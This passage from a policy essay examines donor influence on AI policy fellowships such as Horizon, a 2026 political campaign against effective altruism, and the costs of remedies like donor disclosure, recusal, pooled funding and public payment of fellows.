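They promised to give that money to charity, not to AI safety or to Coefficient. The $5.9 billion is about ten times the Chronicle's figure for Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving, so it presumably includes the rest of the organisation's work, such as malaria nets. The report also gave a combined figure of more than $611 million for donations to candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations. It said that 99.8 per cent of the candidates were Democrats, but that percentage doesn't show how much of the $611 million went to politicians.

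Senior defense officials joined the campaign against effective altruism. In mid-September 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". Critics of the campaign told Fortune that it was a distraction from growing public concern about AI. A Politico poll had found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Forlini), a view most of them probably did not get from effective altruists.

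Bass's post extended the accusation to journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports reporters who cover AI and publishes Transformer. Bass wrote that its "AI Doom articles" had appeared in The Verge, Science, Time and other outlets. According to Bass, the money came from the same sources that stand to gain from Anthropic's growth, so the donors sell both the problem and the solution.

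Tarbell's policy is to refuse money from companies that develop frontier AI and personal gifts from their employees, but it accepts money from Coefficient and Longview. An editor at Time still decides what Time publishes, much as a senator decides what a fellow works on. Bass did not show that a donor had changed an article, but readers can reasonably expect to know who paid the reporter. In its article on Anthropic's donors, Transformer disclosed its own links to Coefficient, Longview and one individual donor as each came up, though it added the Longview disclosure only after publication.

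The attacks had not visibly reduced placements by the summer of 2026. Horizon was still growing that year, and in July a notice at Rutgers University advertised past placements at the Department of War and the White House. This was all before the September campaign. When the 2027 class looks for hosts in April and May, a Pentagon official may hesitate to take a fellow whom colleagues could link to effective altruism. If placements fell at the Pentagon but held steady at other agencies, that would be fairly good evidence of a political effect.

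### What the remedies would cost

Publishing donors' names would be the easiest remedy for the offices to carry out. The House could adopt the Senate's reporting form, and both chambers could add a line naming anyone who supplied more than, say, 10 per cent of the sponsor's income in the past year. Good Ventures would have appeared on that line for Horizon's early fellows. Filling in the form would take a few minutes per fellow, provided Horizon supplied the names.

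Horizon would bear most of the cost of disclosure. Some people give through donor-advised funds for privacy, and the attacks of 2026 gave them more reason to want it. Horizon's reserves are large enough for it to lose a few of these donors. Disclosure also has to name the person behind a donor-advised fund, or donors who want to stay hidden will use one.

Recusal, where a fellow steps aside from certain work, is harder to design. POGO's principle would keep fellows away from any issue in which their backers have an interest. Coefficient has an interest in nearly all AI policy, so an AI specialist it funds could do almost nothing useful. A narrower rule could cover only financial interests. If a major donor owned shares in Anthropic, the fellow would not work on a contract or investigation involving Anthropic, but could work on a law that applied to every developer. The office would lose the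 fellow for a few tasks a year. For this to work, donors would have to disclose their holdings as well as their names.

Pooling money from many donors would reduce each donor's influence, but it would not help much if they all had the same interest. The AI fellows whom AAAS placed in Congress in 2023 had five corporate supporters, all with a stake in AI rules. The Next Web similarly says that the new philanthropy's money comes from "the same handful of companies", whether founders, employees or the companies themselves give it. Anthropic alone has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits. A useful pool would need donors from outside the industry and a cap on each donor's share.

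Congress could also pay for the fellows itself. Replacing the 15 congressional placements that the Washington Examiner counted, at about $150,000 each, would cost:

15 × $150,000 = $2.25 million a year

That is a trivial sum for Congress as a whole, and paying it would end the dispute over private salaries. But the programme would be hard to sustain because it would depend on each year's budget. It would also need a panel to select the fellows, and one controlled by the majority party could cause more trouble than Horizon does.

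A ban on staff paid by outside groups would remove the conflict most completely, but it would also hurt the offices most. A House committee at its staff limit would lose the fellow and could not hire a replacement even if it had the money. The ban would also end the AAAS and Robert Wood Johnson placements, which have attracted far less criticism. Without fellows, many offices would ask lobbyists to explain how AI chips work.
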